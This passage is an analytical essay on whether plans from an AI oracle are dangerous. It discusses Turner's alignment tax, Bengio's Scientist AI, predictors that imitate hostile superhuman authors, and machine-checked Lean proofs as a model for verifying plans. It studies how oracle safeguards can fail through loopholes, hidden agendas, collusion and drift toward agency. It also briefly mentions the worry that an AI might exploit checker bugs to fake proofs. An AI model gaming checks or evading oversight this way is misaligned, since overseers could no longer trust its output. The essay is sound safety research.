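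Bensinger claims that most *plans* that reach a hard goal are dangerous. Turner calls this success-conditioned convergence, and first distinguishes it from instrumental convergence, which is about most *goals*. Bensinger's claim seems to involve no assumption about the AI, because its only assumption is that the plan works, which everybody wants.

But "most" has no definite meaning without a probability for each plan. Bensinger weights plans by length, and Turner replies that this already assumes something about how an AI generates and chooses them. The world determines which plans would work, but the choice among them depends on the AI. An AI that is averse to lying will settle on a different plan from one that hates people, even if both could have written the same plans.

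Turner uses the idea of an alignment tax to separate the two influences. Let *S*(*p*) be the probability that plan *p* succeeds. An AI that cares only about success picks the plan with the highest *S*, and an AI that insists on safety picks the safe plan with the highest *S*. The tax is the difference:

tax = (highest *S* among all plans) − (highest *S* among safe plans)

If the best plan has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 70% chance, the tax is 20 percentage points.

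The tax is at its maximum when no safe plan could succeed at all. Turner's example is the task of torturing everyone forever, where the danger comes from the task itself, whoever does the planning. He notes that neither Bensinger nor Davis thinks brain emulation is like this. At the other extreme, the tax is zero and safe plans are easy to find, so any danger comes from the way the AI chooses. In between, the size of the tax depends on the world, but whether the AI chooses a safe plan despite it depends on the AI's selection rule. The claim that an AI won't choose a safe plan is therefore a claim about the AI, and Turner adds that this is still true if the reason for expecting it is that reckless AIs make more money.

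A decent owner of an oracle would surely much prefer a safe plan with a 70% chance of producing a brain emulation to a deadly plan with a 90% chance, because a plan that kills everyone has not succeeded even if it produces the emulation. The deadly plan would be chosen only if the oracle's rule counts the emulation and ignores the deaths, or if nobody can tell which plans are safe.

Turner's zero-tax case combines two separate quantities, the tax and the share of working plans that are safe. Suppose a thousand plans are all certain to work but only ten are safe. The tax is zero, because the best safe plan works as well as any other, yet a plan drawn at random will nearly always be harmful. The tax matters for a system that looks for the plan most likely to succeed, but the risk from a system that draws plans at random depends on the share of working plans that are safe.

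Turner's criticism is also a little unfair to Bensinger, who did say something about how AIs choose plans. He argues separately that present methods are on track to produce things more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of John von Neumanns (von Neumann was a brilliant mathematician). He also writes that people need a system that somehow draws from a much narrower and safer set of plans. So he agrees that the selection rule matters, and he overstates his own case when he says the danger is in the task itself.

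The separate step is harder to accept than the thought experiment. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and a plan that resembles human plans is not random. Bensinger replies that a system doesn't have to be human to imitate humans, any more than it has to be a cloud to model clouds. This is a good answer to the claim that imitation guarantees a human-like mind. But a good imitator's output looks human however it works internally, at least until someone asks it for a plan that no human could have written.

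### Gas in two containers

One reader of Turner's post thought he had shown too little. Suppose two equal containers of gas are joined by an opening with a sliding door, and someone without special equipment tries to close the door when more than 55% of the particles are on the left. They will fail, and the natural explanation is that hardly any arrangements of the particles are that uneven. In principle, a device could track the particles and move the door rapidly to let them through in only one direction. But it would be strange to object to the explanation on those grounds when the person has no such device.

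The reader suggested that brain emulation might be similar. Perhaps most computer programs of a certain length that lead to a brain emulation within a month also kill everyone, and perhaps this is a sound first explanation of why a particular AI's attempt would do so. Pointing out that some other way of choosing programs would be safe doesn't refute that explanation. The reader took no firm view on whether the comparison holds, and said only that Turner's argument had not settled the matter. Turner disagreed somewhat, and maintained that it is still wrong to blame the programs *instead of* the way people come to pick one.

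The comparison shows that the counting argument needs two conditions. Near-even arrangements of the particles must vastly outnumber uneven ones, and the person at the door must know nothing about where the particles are. Counting explains the behaviour of a mug of air so well because both conditions hold. With 100 particles, more than 55% will be on the left about 14% of the time. With 1,000, this happens about once in 1,400 tries. With 10²², roughly the number in a large mug of air, the odds against it are 1 followed by some 20 billion billion zeros.

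Neither condition clearly holds for plans. If harmful plans outnumber safe ones by 99 to 1, knowing the answers to about seven yes-or-no questions is enough to make the chances even, provided each answer rules out half of the remaining harmful plans and none of the safe ones. The people who build and train an oracle know something about which plans are safe, but if the ratio is closer to that of the gas, nothing they know will make any difference. Bensinger and Wentworth give reasons to think the ratio is large, but neither gives a way to estimate it.

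### A thousand plans

The risk of following an oracle's plan depends on how the oracle chooses it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 plans would produce a fast brain emulation, of which 990 would kill everyone and 10 are safe. If the oracle is equally likely to choose any of them, the chance of a harmful plan is 99%. This calculation assumes complete ignorance, meaning that the oracle's way of choosing has nothing to do with whether a plan is safe.

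Now suppose the oracle has a filter that removes 99.9% of the harmful plans and keeps all the safe ones. On average, 0.99 harmful plans remain alongside the 10 safe ones. The chance of drawing a harmful plan falls to 0.99 in 10.99, or about 9%, even though the world and the original thousand plans are the same as before.

Suppose next that each safe plan is 10 bits longer, perhaps because sparing people takes extra instructions, and that the oracle weights plans by length as Bensinger does. Each safe plan then has 1/1,024 of the weight of a harmful one, so the 10 safe plans together have about a hundredth of the weight of one harmful plan. With the same filter, the chosen plan is again harmful about 99% of the time, because the penalty for length almost exactly cancels the filter's effect.

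The three results follow from one formula. If *e* is the share of harmful plans that get past the filter and *b* is the number of extra bits in a safe plan, then:

odds of harm = (990 ÷ 10) × *e* × 2^*b*

With a filter this good, safe plans need to be only a little over three bits longer than dangerous ones for the chosen plan to be as likely dangerous as safe. That is about the information needed to pick one item out of ten, so even a modest preference for short plans can undo a very good filter. This is the best argument in the example for taking Bensinger seriously.

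The same formula can also support his critics. Suppose that training on human writing makes an oracle 1,024 times *more* likely to produce any given safe plan than any given harmful one. The chance of harm is then about 9% without a filter and about one in 10,000 with it. In this example, the AI habits that Turner emphasizes shift the odds toward safety by 10 bits, as much as Bensinger's preference for short plans shifts them toward harm.

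The result depends most on the assumption about the filter, which is also the most doubtful one. The example assumes that every harmful plan is equally likely to get past the filter. If the filter cannot detect the harm in 50 of the 990, those 50 will always get through, and the chance of harm in the equal draw rises from 9% to about 84%. A filter that is too strict also raises the chance of harm. If it removes nine of the 10 safe plans along with 99.9% of the harmful ones, the chance is about 50%.

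By Turner's definition, the alignment tax is zero throughout this example, since all 1,000 plans succeed. All the differences come from how the oracle chooses. If the safe plans were less likely to work, an oracle that took the plan with the best chance of success would never pick a safe one. Quantilizers are an attempt to avoid this by choosing at random from the better plans that a person might have written.

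### Optimising hard for success

Despite his criticism, Turner grants that a weaker claim might be true. He says that if developers optimise an AI hard for success, it may by default come to favour dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. This claim is about the effects of a certain kind of training, which is much closer to what Bensinger needs than a count of plans.

Arbital's comparison of chess programs suggests how it might come about. A program from 1985 could have a visible quirk, such as moving its queen too often. By 2015 the best programs had no quirks that a person could detect, and the only explanation anyone could give for a move was that it led to a win. If the only goal is to succeed at brain emulation, a habit of choosing plans that spare people is also a quirk. Training that rewards only success will tend to remove the habit if it makes success less likely.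 If the habit has no effect on success, such training will tend neither to remove it nor to create it.

Training of this kind may be hard to avoid for the most ambitious goals. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that an AI able to do difficult new science, on the scale of curing cancer, will behave roughly as if it chooses actions to bring about an outcome. Nobody knows the steps of such a task in advance, so people have to specify it by its result, and the AI has to get around unforeseen obstacles.

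An oracle seems to avoid this problem, because its users can ask a new question whenever they meet an obstacle. Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 dialogue, anticipated this and argued that if an AI and its users keep revising a plan together until it works, the whole process still steers the world towards a result. But each new question also gives people another chance to reject what the oracle offers, so their preferences become part of the selection rule.

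Soares also compared a strong plan to a laser, whose light is powerful because it all moves together. If people know that a plan is strong enough to force the world into a narrow outcome, they can infer that its parts work together, but not what that outcome is. In Bensinger's thought experiment, nobody knows anything about the plan except that it will work, and in that case he may well be right that pressing the button would be fatal. The owner of a real oracle would also know how its developers had trained it and how it chose the plan. That knowledge is reassuring only if something in the process favours plans that leave people alive. If the developers rewarded the oracle for success alone, and safe plans are much rarer or less likely to work, its plan will probably be harmful even though the oracle has no aims.

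## Asking the Scientist AI for a plan

Developers could reward an oracle for something other than successful plans. Bengio and colleagues would train their Scientist AI to explain its data as well as possible, and would give it no goals for what people do with its answers. The argument about plans assumes an oracle without goals, and this design comes close to one.

### A model of the world and a machine that answers

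The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The machine's basic answer is a probability. If a doctor asks whether a new drug lowers blood pressure in most patients, the machine returns a number such as 0.34.

That number is an average over many theories, weighted by their probabilities. Each theory starts with a probability that halves for every extra bit in its description, then rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the data. The updated probability is called the posterior. Suppose the drug's chances are 10% under theories with a combined posterior of 0.7, and 90% under the rest, with 0.3. The answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. Nobody could compute this sum over every possible theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate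 it.

The designers rely on several features to keep the Scientist AI from having goals. In reinforcement learning, developers reward an AI for results, and the AI may learn to earn the reward by changing the world. The Scientist AI learns from a fixed collection of data and can improve its score only by changing its own internal settings. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. A theory with a hidden agenda would also do badly against competing theories, because the agenda takes extra bits to describe and plotting a takeover uses computation needed for accurate predictions.

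This is a stronger claim than saying that the system can only write text. *Advanced nonagent*, an article about designs that stop short of full agency, points out that an AI confined to a text channel may still be an agent internally, choosing its words for their effects and treating its readers as part of the environment. The Scientist AI is supposed to have nothing inside it that chooses words that way.

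Bengio and colleagues accept that asking for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even though no reward is involved. They worry that sampling plans that are likely to work might mimic reward maximisation. They also worry about goals that are hard to reach within the safety rules, because a system that looks for a way to satisfy both the goal and the rules may find loopholes in the rules.

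### Three ways to ask

Suppose a health ministry wants to end dengue fever, which mosquitoes spread. Its staff might ask the Scientist AI, "What will happen if we release sterile male mosquitoes in every city?" The staff have already thought of the plan. The system assumes the release goes ahead and estimates the chances of various results. It may have to search hard for good explanations, but it never compares one plan with another.

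The staff can't simply ask the system what will happen. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a more mathematical account of the design, defines a question as a pair of statements, *x* and *y*. The system, called the Predictor, returns the probability that *y* is true given *x*. Someone therefore has to think of the possibility that another species of mosquito will move in before the staff can ask about it.

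The staff might instead write ten plans and ask which of them works. The system estimates how likely each plan is to work, and somebody picks the one with the highest estimate. The staff did most of the search when they wrote the list. Picking one plan out of ten takes only about 3.3 bits of information, so the system contributes little to the choice.

But the staff can keep sending lists. After a million lists the system has rated ten million plans, and choosing the best takes about 23 bits. If a computer program writes the lists, hardly anyone will have read the rejected plans, and the program and the oracle together carry out the search. Raymond D, a LessWrong user who criticised the Scientist AI proposal in 2025, uses chess to show how little work such a search can take. An AI that classifies chess moves by quality isn't playing chess, but a typical position has only about 35 legal moves,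 so anybody can have the classifier rate them all and play the best one.

Nobody can list every plan for ending dengue fever, so the ministry would be tempted to ask, "Write a plan that works." It may seem odd that a machine that outputs probabilities could do this. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how it could produce text. For each word that might come next, someone defines a statement that is true if the finished text continues with that word. The Predictor's probabilities for these statements are then the same kind of numbers that a language model uses to write. Their purpose is to show that the design gives up none of a language model's predictive power, but the same device will write plans if someone adds the condition that the plan succeeds:

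P(next word | words so far, the plan succeeds)

To get this probability right for even the first word, the system has to take account of all the plans that begin with that word and how likely each is to succeed. Calculating the probability therefore involves searching for plans, even though no programmer wrote an instruction to do so, and most of that search is over before the ministry has read anything.

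The critique *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a system asked how to cure cancer could list steps that include building an AI agent to cure it. That answer would be truthful, and a preference for short plans would make it more likely.

The ministry could add a safety rule to the condition, for instance by requiring that the plan succeed and cause no deaths within ten years. A plan that causes deaths only from the eleventh year onward would still meet this rule. How much this matters depends on how hard the goal is. Suppose a thousand plans would reach the goal, all of them deadly, and the rule mistakenly allows ten. The system can then return only those ten. If the goal were easier and a million harmless plans also reached it, only about one acceptable plan in 100,000 would be a loophole. Bengio and colleagues would have the system consider every plausible reading of a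 safety rule and block outputs that probably break any of them. This ought to block the plan with delayed deaths, but it will miss a harm that no plausible reading of the rule covers.

The Scientist AI's designers already want it to do a small version of this search. To help with research, they would train a separate generator to propose experiments, favoring those likely to reveal more about which theory is right. Each proposed experiment is a short plan. The designers also want the system to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments, so they evidently don't assume that a search for knowledge will stay harmless without safeguards. But experiments differ from a plan to stop every rival AI project in that scientists can look at them one at a time, and most of them affect very little outside the laboratory.

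### Who would have written such a plan?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe a stranger problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is about getting useful work safely from systems that only predict. To predict a document's text, a system also has to infer what sort of author wrote it. Specifying that the document is extraordinarily good changes that inference.

An example with invented numbers shows how far. Suppose someone asks a predictor for the text of a plan that stopped every rival AI project. Nearly all plans have ordinary human authors, so the prior probability of an ordinary author is 0.999999, but such authors succeed at this task only once in 10 billion attempts. There is also a one-in-a-million chance that the author is superhuman, perhaps some future AI, with unknown aims. That author succeeds one time in ten. The probability of each kind of author together with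 success is:

ordinary: 0.999999 × 0.0000000001 ≈ 1 in 10 billion

superhuman: 0.000001 × 0.1 = 1 in 10 million

Given that the plan succeeded, the superhuman author is about 1,000 times more likely. The predictor has made no mistake and has no goals, but the text it produces is what a superhuman author with unknown aims would probably have written. Those aims may be good, but if they aren't, the readers are dealing with Yudkowsky's hostile author.

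This also explains how sampling can mimic maximisation. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system writes a particular plan is proportional to two things:

P(plan | success) ∝ P(plan) × P(success | plan)

P(plan) is how likely the plan was to come up regardless of the goal. If the goal is easy, many familiar plans have a decent chance of success, so P(plan) dominates and the output looks like something a person would write. If nearly every familiar plan would fail, the chance of success dominates, and a sampled plan looks much like one chosen by an agent that considers only the chance of success.

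The Scientist AI may not need to take authors into account when it rates a plan. Its training data distinguish "somebody wrote that the plan works" from "the plan works", and the staff can ask about the second without mentioning any author. This is a real advantage over a language model. But to write a plan, the formula needs a value for P(plan). If that value comes from human documents, it also reflects the people who wrote them. If it comes from the length of the plan, the ministry is drawing something very like Bensinger's random plan.

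### Refusing improbable premises

Bengio and colleagues would have the system refuse questions whose premise is extremely improbable. Their reason is mathematical. The probability of *y* given *x* is a fraction:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*x* and *y*) ÷ P(*x*)

If *x* is impossible, the fraction is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits the training objective equally well. A hidden process inside the system could use that freedom to choose answers for its own ends. If *x* is possible but very unlikely, the fraction is defined, but small numerical errors can make it badly wrong, and a capable AI with conflicting instructions may find a convoluted way around the safety rules. So they suggest that the system reject the question when the probability of *x* is below a small threshold, especially if an answer could do harm.

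The same rule limits the superhuman author's share. That author and success can't both occur more often than the author occurs, so:

P(superhuman | success) ≤ P(superhuman) ÷ P(success)

If superhuman authors have a prior of one in a million and the system rejects any premise less likely than one in 10,000, then at most 1% of the plans it writes can come from them. This protection barely restricts everyday goals. If ordinary authors succeeded at a task once in 1,000 attempts, the premise would pass easily, and an ordinary author would be about 10,000 times more likely than a superhuman one.

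The system won't give a plan for a pivotal act. In the example, it refuses because the premise that some plan stopped every rival has a probability of about one in 10 million. Such a refusal is to be expected, since Yudkowsky reserves the term for acts that people couldn't already perform, which makes it very unlikely that they would find a plan for one.

If the owner lowered the threshold to one in 100 million, the question would get through, but only because the plan might have a superhuman author. With ordinary authors alone, the question's probability would be one in 10 billion. Specifying that an ordinary person wrote the plan would make the premise about 1,000 times less likely than the one the system refused.

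A more promising idea is for the owner to ask for each step only after the last one has worked. Suppose a plan has seven steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of working if the earlier ones worked. The whole plan has the same chance of one in 10 million, but no single question has an improbable premise, because the earlier steps have already succeeded. People can also check what has happened after every step. But Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn the system into an agent by feeding it the results of each action and asking what to do next.

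The threshold would also protect less as superhuman AI became more common, and could eventually let nearly everything through. If the prior probability of a superhuman author rose to 1%, the premise of a successful plan would have a probability of about one in 1,000 and would pass the original threshold. The superhuman author would then be about 10 million times more likely than an ordinary one.

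### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Bengio and colleagues have two ways of handling forecasts that make themselves true, like the one about the failing bank. In the 2026 paper, they have the Predictor treat the release of its own answer as an event that affects the world. A forecast *q* is consistent if it is still the Predictor's forecast after allowing for the effect of releasing it:

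*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(released forecast = *q*))

*Q* is the Predictor, and "do" marks something that people bring about rather than observe. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 95% chance if they withdraw their money, which they do only if the published chance of failure is 30% or more. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would each prove accurate if published, so both are honest. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the Predictor, therefore has to choose between them by following explicit rules that people can inspect.

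Sometimes no forecast is consistent. For example, drivers might avoid a road whenever the published chance of a traffic jam is over 50%, which lowers the real chance to 10%, and crowd onto it otherwise, which raises the real chance to 90%. Every forecast would then be wrong once published. The scaffold can pick the least wrong forecast, but in this case it is still off by about 40 percentage points.

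The other method is the counterfactual question from the 2025 paper. Here, the system would be asked how likely the jam is if someone deletes the forecast before anyone reads it. The answer is 90%, and because it doesn't depend on how anyone reacts, the system has no incentive to steer drivers. However, the answer stops being accurate once people read it. Bengio and colleagues would also have a second copy of the system judge whether releasing the answer might do harm.

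*Underspecification of Oracle AI* agrees that counterfactual questions can make an oracle much safer, but the benefit depends on the exact question, how the model represents it internally and whether several oracles interact. The counterfactuals that people have some idea how to implement are less safe than others that they have no idea how to implement. Raymond D thinks the method basically fails if systems collude.

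When the ministry wants a plan, it could ask what would happen if the oracle's output vanished but people found the same plan elsewhere and followed it. That removes any influence the oracle gains by being the source. But if the plan releases something that kills the bees, the bees will die regardless of where the plan came from.

### Does acting on the answers make it an agent?

When Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of their proposal on LessWrong in 2025, one reader objected that acting on the system's advice in any way makes it an agent. If that were right, the Scientist AI would be either useless or no safer than the systems it is meant to replace.

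Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, called this claim clearly untrue. He argued that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An agent therefore has to adapt its outputs to what people will do with them. An oracle chooses its answers by something like truth, which doesn't depend on how people will respond. He set aside self-fulfilling forecasts and assumed that developers had built the oracle as specified.

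Suppose an investor secretly decides to do the opposite of whatever the system advises. If an agent is trying to get the investor to buy a certain share and finds out about the decision, it will recommend selling. An honest oracle that puts the chance of the price rising at 60% will still put it at 60%, even though the investor will now act differently, with different effects.

Another reader replied with a case in which someone asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and copies the answer straight in. The reader asked whether an oracle trained only for truth could end up pushing the world towards some outcome when people use it this way. The thread doesn't settle the question.

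The robot example passes MacDermott's test but still poses a problem for his argument. Suppose someone asks an oracle which code would make the robot tidy the house. The true answer doesn't depend on whether anybody runs the code. But because of what the question asks, an answer is true only if the code would have that effect. A truthful oracle therefore returns an output selected to achieve the asker's goal, even though it has no goal of its own here.

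Requiring the oracle's answers to be true also does little to narrow the choice of plan. Thousands of programs might make the robot tidy the house, and "this code would tidy the house" is true of all of them, including some that throw away the owner's letters. The selection rule again determines which program the owner receives, and for an oracle that writes plans, it matters more than honesty does.

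MacDermott conceded part of this, agreeing that people could get more agency out of an oracle by asking it for plans or by connecting it to the world in a feedback loop. The feedback loop worried him much more, and he offered to explain why separately. The person he was talking to thought plans were plausibly less worrying, but not certainly. A decent argument for MacDermott's view is that a written plan can't react when people start to resist it, while a system in a loop can. This argument is weaker for a plan that people can carry out only once, such as one to destroy the world's AI chips, or for a plan whose first step is to build an agent.

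Raymond D made a broader criticism. He thought the proposals would push systems away from agency, but that the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and everything else. He believed people could easily turn an oracle into an agent by accident once its outputs had any regular way of affecting the world. He also expected a system that can predict how agents reach their goals to learn how to reach goals itself. MacDermott, who said that the paper's arguments represented Yoshua Bengio's views more than his own, preferred to think of a spectrum, from a system that developers train on a company's share price over several years to one that they score directly on its answers, whatever those answers lead to. He would expect the first kind of training to produce a powerful agent and thought the second much less likely to do so.

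A further comment raised a difficulty that applies particularly to pivotal acts. Agency is useful, so a system with less of it may need more computing power to reach the same level of ability. If more computing power also tends to produce more agency, some of the safety gained by reducing agency is lost. The commenter didn't know which effect was larger and suspected that it would depend on the level of ability required. A plan to stop every rival requires enough ability for this problem to arise, while a better weather forecast doesn't.

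### Training that ignores consequences

MacDermott assumed that developers could build an oracle to specification. The 2026 paper largely examines whether they can. Bengio and colleagues want a Predictor that is disinterested, meaning it has no stake in the effects of its predictions. They therefore require what they call consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the process may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects or hopes will happen, when people use its answers.

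This requirement rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out choosing between versions of a system by their accuracy after release, which many developers would do without thinking. If a company released two versions of a forecasting system and kept whichever was more accurate after a year, a version that made the world more predictable would have an advantage. The company must instead choose using only the data it had before the release, though it may record later events as ordinary observations for a new round of training. The Predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers, so long as nobody trains it to prefer some consequences over others.

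Training involves chance, so even a good process might turn out a bad Predictor. The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5.26, limits how often this happens. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of some harmful event *H* above a safety limit, *A*_safe. At every step *t* of training:

ν_*t*{*Q* : *Q* is dangerous} ≤ *C*_bad(*H*, *A*_safe) × *R*_shell(*H*, *A*_safe)

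The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step *t*. For the right side, suppose all possible Predictors are sorted into bands by their score on the training objective. *R*_shell is the largest share of any band that is dangerous before training starts to favour some Predictors over others. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous to begin with, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

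The conclusion therefore depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but measure neither. They expect *C*_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors and could favour them only by accident. This argument is reasonable but limited, since accidents in training are not rare.

The case for a small *R*_shell depends on the harm requiring many coordinated errors, or very large ones. Suppose a scheme works only if the Predictor underestimates the danger on 20 separate questions, and one Predictor in ten makes each mistake, independently of the others. Then only one Predictor in 100 billion billion makes all 20. If the scheme depends on only one question, the share is one in ten.

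A plan can cause harm through one overlooked side effect. Asking 20 questions about its safety instead of one won't help if the same missing fact makes all 20 answers wrong. The theorem gives good protection against a Predictor that deceives its users as part of a long scheme, but much less against a plan with one fatal flaw that a cautious reader had no reason to ask about.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. It also doesn't cover hostile prompts or groups of Predictors that interact, and it doesn't show that the data contain enough information to reveal the relevant hazards.

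Misuse isn't relevant here, because the argument about plans assumes an owner with good aims. Yudkowsky and Bensinger are warning about honest mistakes and hazards that the data don't reveal. The exclusion of agents matters almost as much. In this design, the scaffold does any creative search and the Predictor checks what the scaffold proposes, so the theorem doesn't cover the part of the system that writes the plan.

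The result is still useful to the owner who has ten plans and wants an honest opinion of them. A checker with no stake in the outcome can't be bribed with half the universe, and the theorem gives some reason to think developers could build such a checker.

Such a checker would be limited by the data it had to learn from. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, because there is never any guarantee of having found them all. The 2026 theorem also defines danger by the posterior, which reflects what someone could reasonably anticipate from the data rather than what is true. A perfect Predictor trained on everything chemists knew in 1930 would probably have assigned a low probability to chlorofluorocarbons damaging the ozone layer, but it would still have counted as safe by the theorem's definition.

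## Demanding an explanation: the machine-checked proofs of 2026

An owner who distrusts a plan can simply ask the oracle to explain it, and refuse to act until the explanation makes sense.

An explanation can show that a plan will reach its goal, why it will, or what else it will do. In the twentieth century, health officials in many countries released mosquitofish to eat mosquito larvae. An official could have shown a town that the larvae had vanished from a test pond and explained that the fish had eaten them, but the town still would not have known that mosquitofish also eat the tadpoles of native frogs. Yudkowsky and Bensinger assume that the oracle's plan will reach its goal, so an explanation answers their argument only if it covers the plan's side effects.

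Knowing why a plan works helps people find its side effects, but only if they think to ask about them. For example, someone who knows that the fish eat small animals in ponds can ask what other small animals live there.

In late 2026, AI began to produce important proofs faster than anyone could read them, and mathematicians had to think hard about what they wanted from an explanation.

### Seventeen million lines

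On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Reading it full time at ten seconds a line would take almost 24 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

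Nobody had read the whole proof, and Alpöge had yet to master much of the mathematics around it. People could trust it anyway because they knew exactly what it was supposed to prove. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis whose wording experts had vetted, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had any say in what counted as success. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the two-line statement that whenever the Riemann zeta function of a number *s* equals zero, the real part of *s* is 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The community copied this statement into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved it.

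They also didn't need to trust the author. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking, and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of notes on an MIT lecture, describes the kernel as trusted and the proofs it checks as untrusted. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether the proof comes from a professor or from an AI that is trying to fool its readers.

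The kernel could contain a mistake. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people using AI found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers that year. Some began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an AI agent try this unless asked to, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee relies on the standard axioms of set theory. Sutherland ran con-leche on the Riemann proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, and it accepted the proof in a little over three minutes. Several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted it.

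Checking a proof can have side effects, because Lean code can do other things while it compiles. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an earlier case, Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the machine. For the Riemann proof, the checkers used an exported copy that contained only the logical steps and could not run anything.

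The mathematicians could therefore discard the part of the output that might have affected the world without losing anything they wanted. The owner of an oracle can't do this with a plan, because the owner wants the plan's effect on the world.

### Writing down what people want

Even in mathematics, a computer can't verify that the statement it checks is the one people meant. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

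An expert would spot that quickly. Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom has announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. By far the best evidence that Axiom had stated the theorem correctly was that its system had proved it.

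People can also misunderstand what a computer has checked. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

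For the plan to destroy the world's AI chips, people could state the goal almost exactly, perhaps as "no chip faster than a certain speed still works", but they have no exact statement of "and nothing unacceptable happens". They could start a list of conditions, such as no deaths, no damage to other machines and no lasting change to soil or water, but each would need a definition. For example, they would have to decide whether a patient's death counts if it happens because a hospital computer contained a GPU and failed. Even with perfect definitions, the list would cover only the effects somebody had thought of.

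A computer can also only check a proof about a model of the world, not about the world itself. The Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that a molecular machine stops after 1,000 copies would also need assumptions about chemistry, heat and radiation everywhere the machine might reach. Engineers already have this problem with software. They have proved that some small operating systems meet their specifications exactly, provided the hardware works as its manual describes. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data in some memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. A software proof that assumed the memory worked could not have ruled this out.

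Partial proofs would still be useful. Suppose a proof shows that copying stops at 1,000 as long as the machine's counter works. People then know to test the counter, and they can heat it, freeze it and irradiate it before releasing anything. They are much better off than if they had to test the entire machine without knowing what mattered.

### Learning why it works

Mathematicians wanted to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true as well as that it is. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) shows how quickly work on an explanation began. By 22 November, two days after the proof's release, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright, so the explanation was still an unfinished draft even though the proof was certain.

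On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof about 76,000 lines long, less than half a per cent of the original's length. Reading it full-time at ten seconds a line would take about five weeks. They also posted a readable edition of 300,000 lines, which would take about five months at the same speed. Clearer explanations are often longer, though each line may be easier to follow.

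The short proof was trustworthy because its five theorems were identical to the original ones and the checkers accepted it. If Sernau and colleagues had left out a necessary step, the checkers would have rejected the result. The owner of an oracle could similarly ask for a shorter account of a ten-thousand-page plan, but nobody has a checker for summaries of plans. If the oracle cuts the plan to fifty pages, it may leave out an important one.

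Longer explanations have a different problem, which is the time needed to study them. Eli expects that a planning oracle would often have to write textbooks on whole fields it had invented, and that large numbers of users would spend a very long time exploring simulations of each plan. Doctoral students need several years to master a field even when the textbooks and teachers already exist. If rivals will catch up in about two years, as Yudkowsky expects, people studying a plan for a pivotal act may run out of time before they understand it.

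One academic conference, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), already requires authors to explain their work. Every paper submitted for 2027 must come with a video in which an author does so. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the conference introduced this rule because AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers solving important problems without understanding those problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers worry that such authors couldn't answer basic questions about their results. They describe the new rules, which also limit each author to five papers, as an experiment.

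The video should last 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject even a paper with a correct proof for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits.

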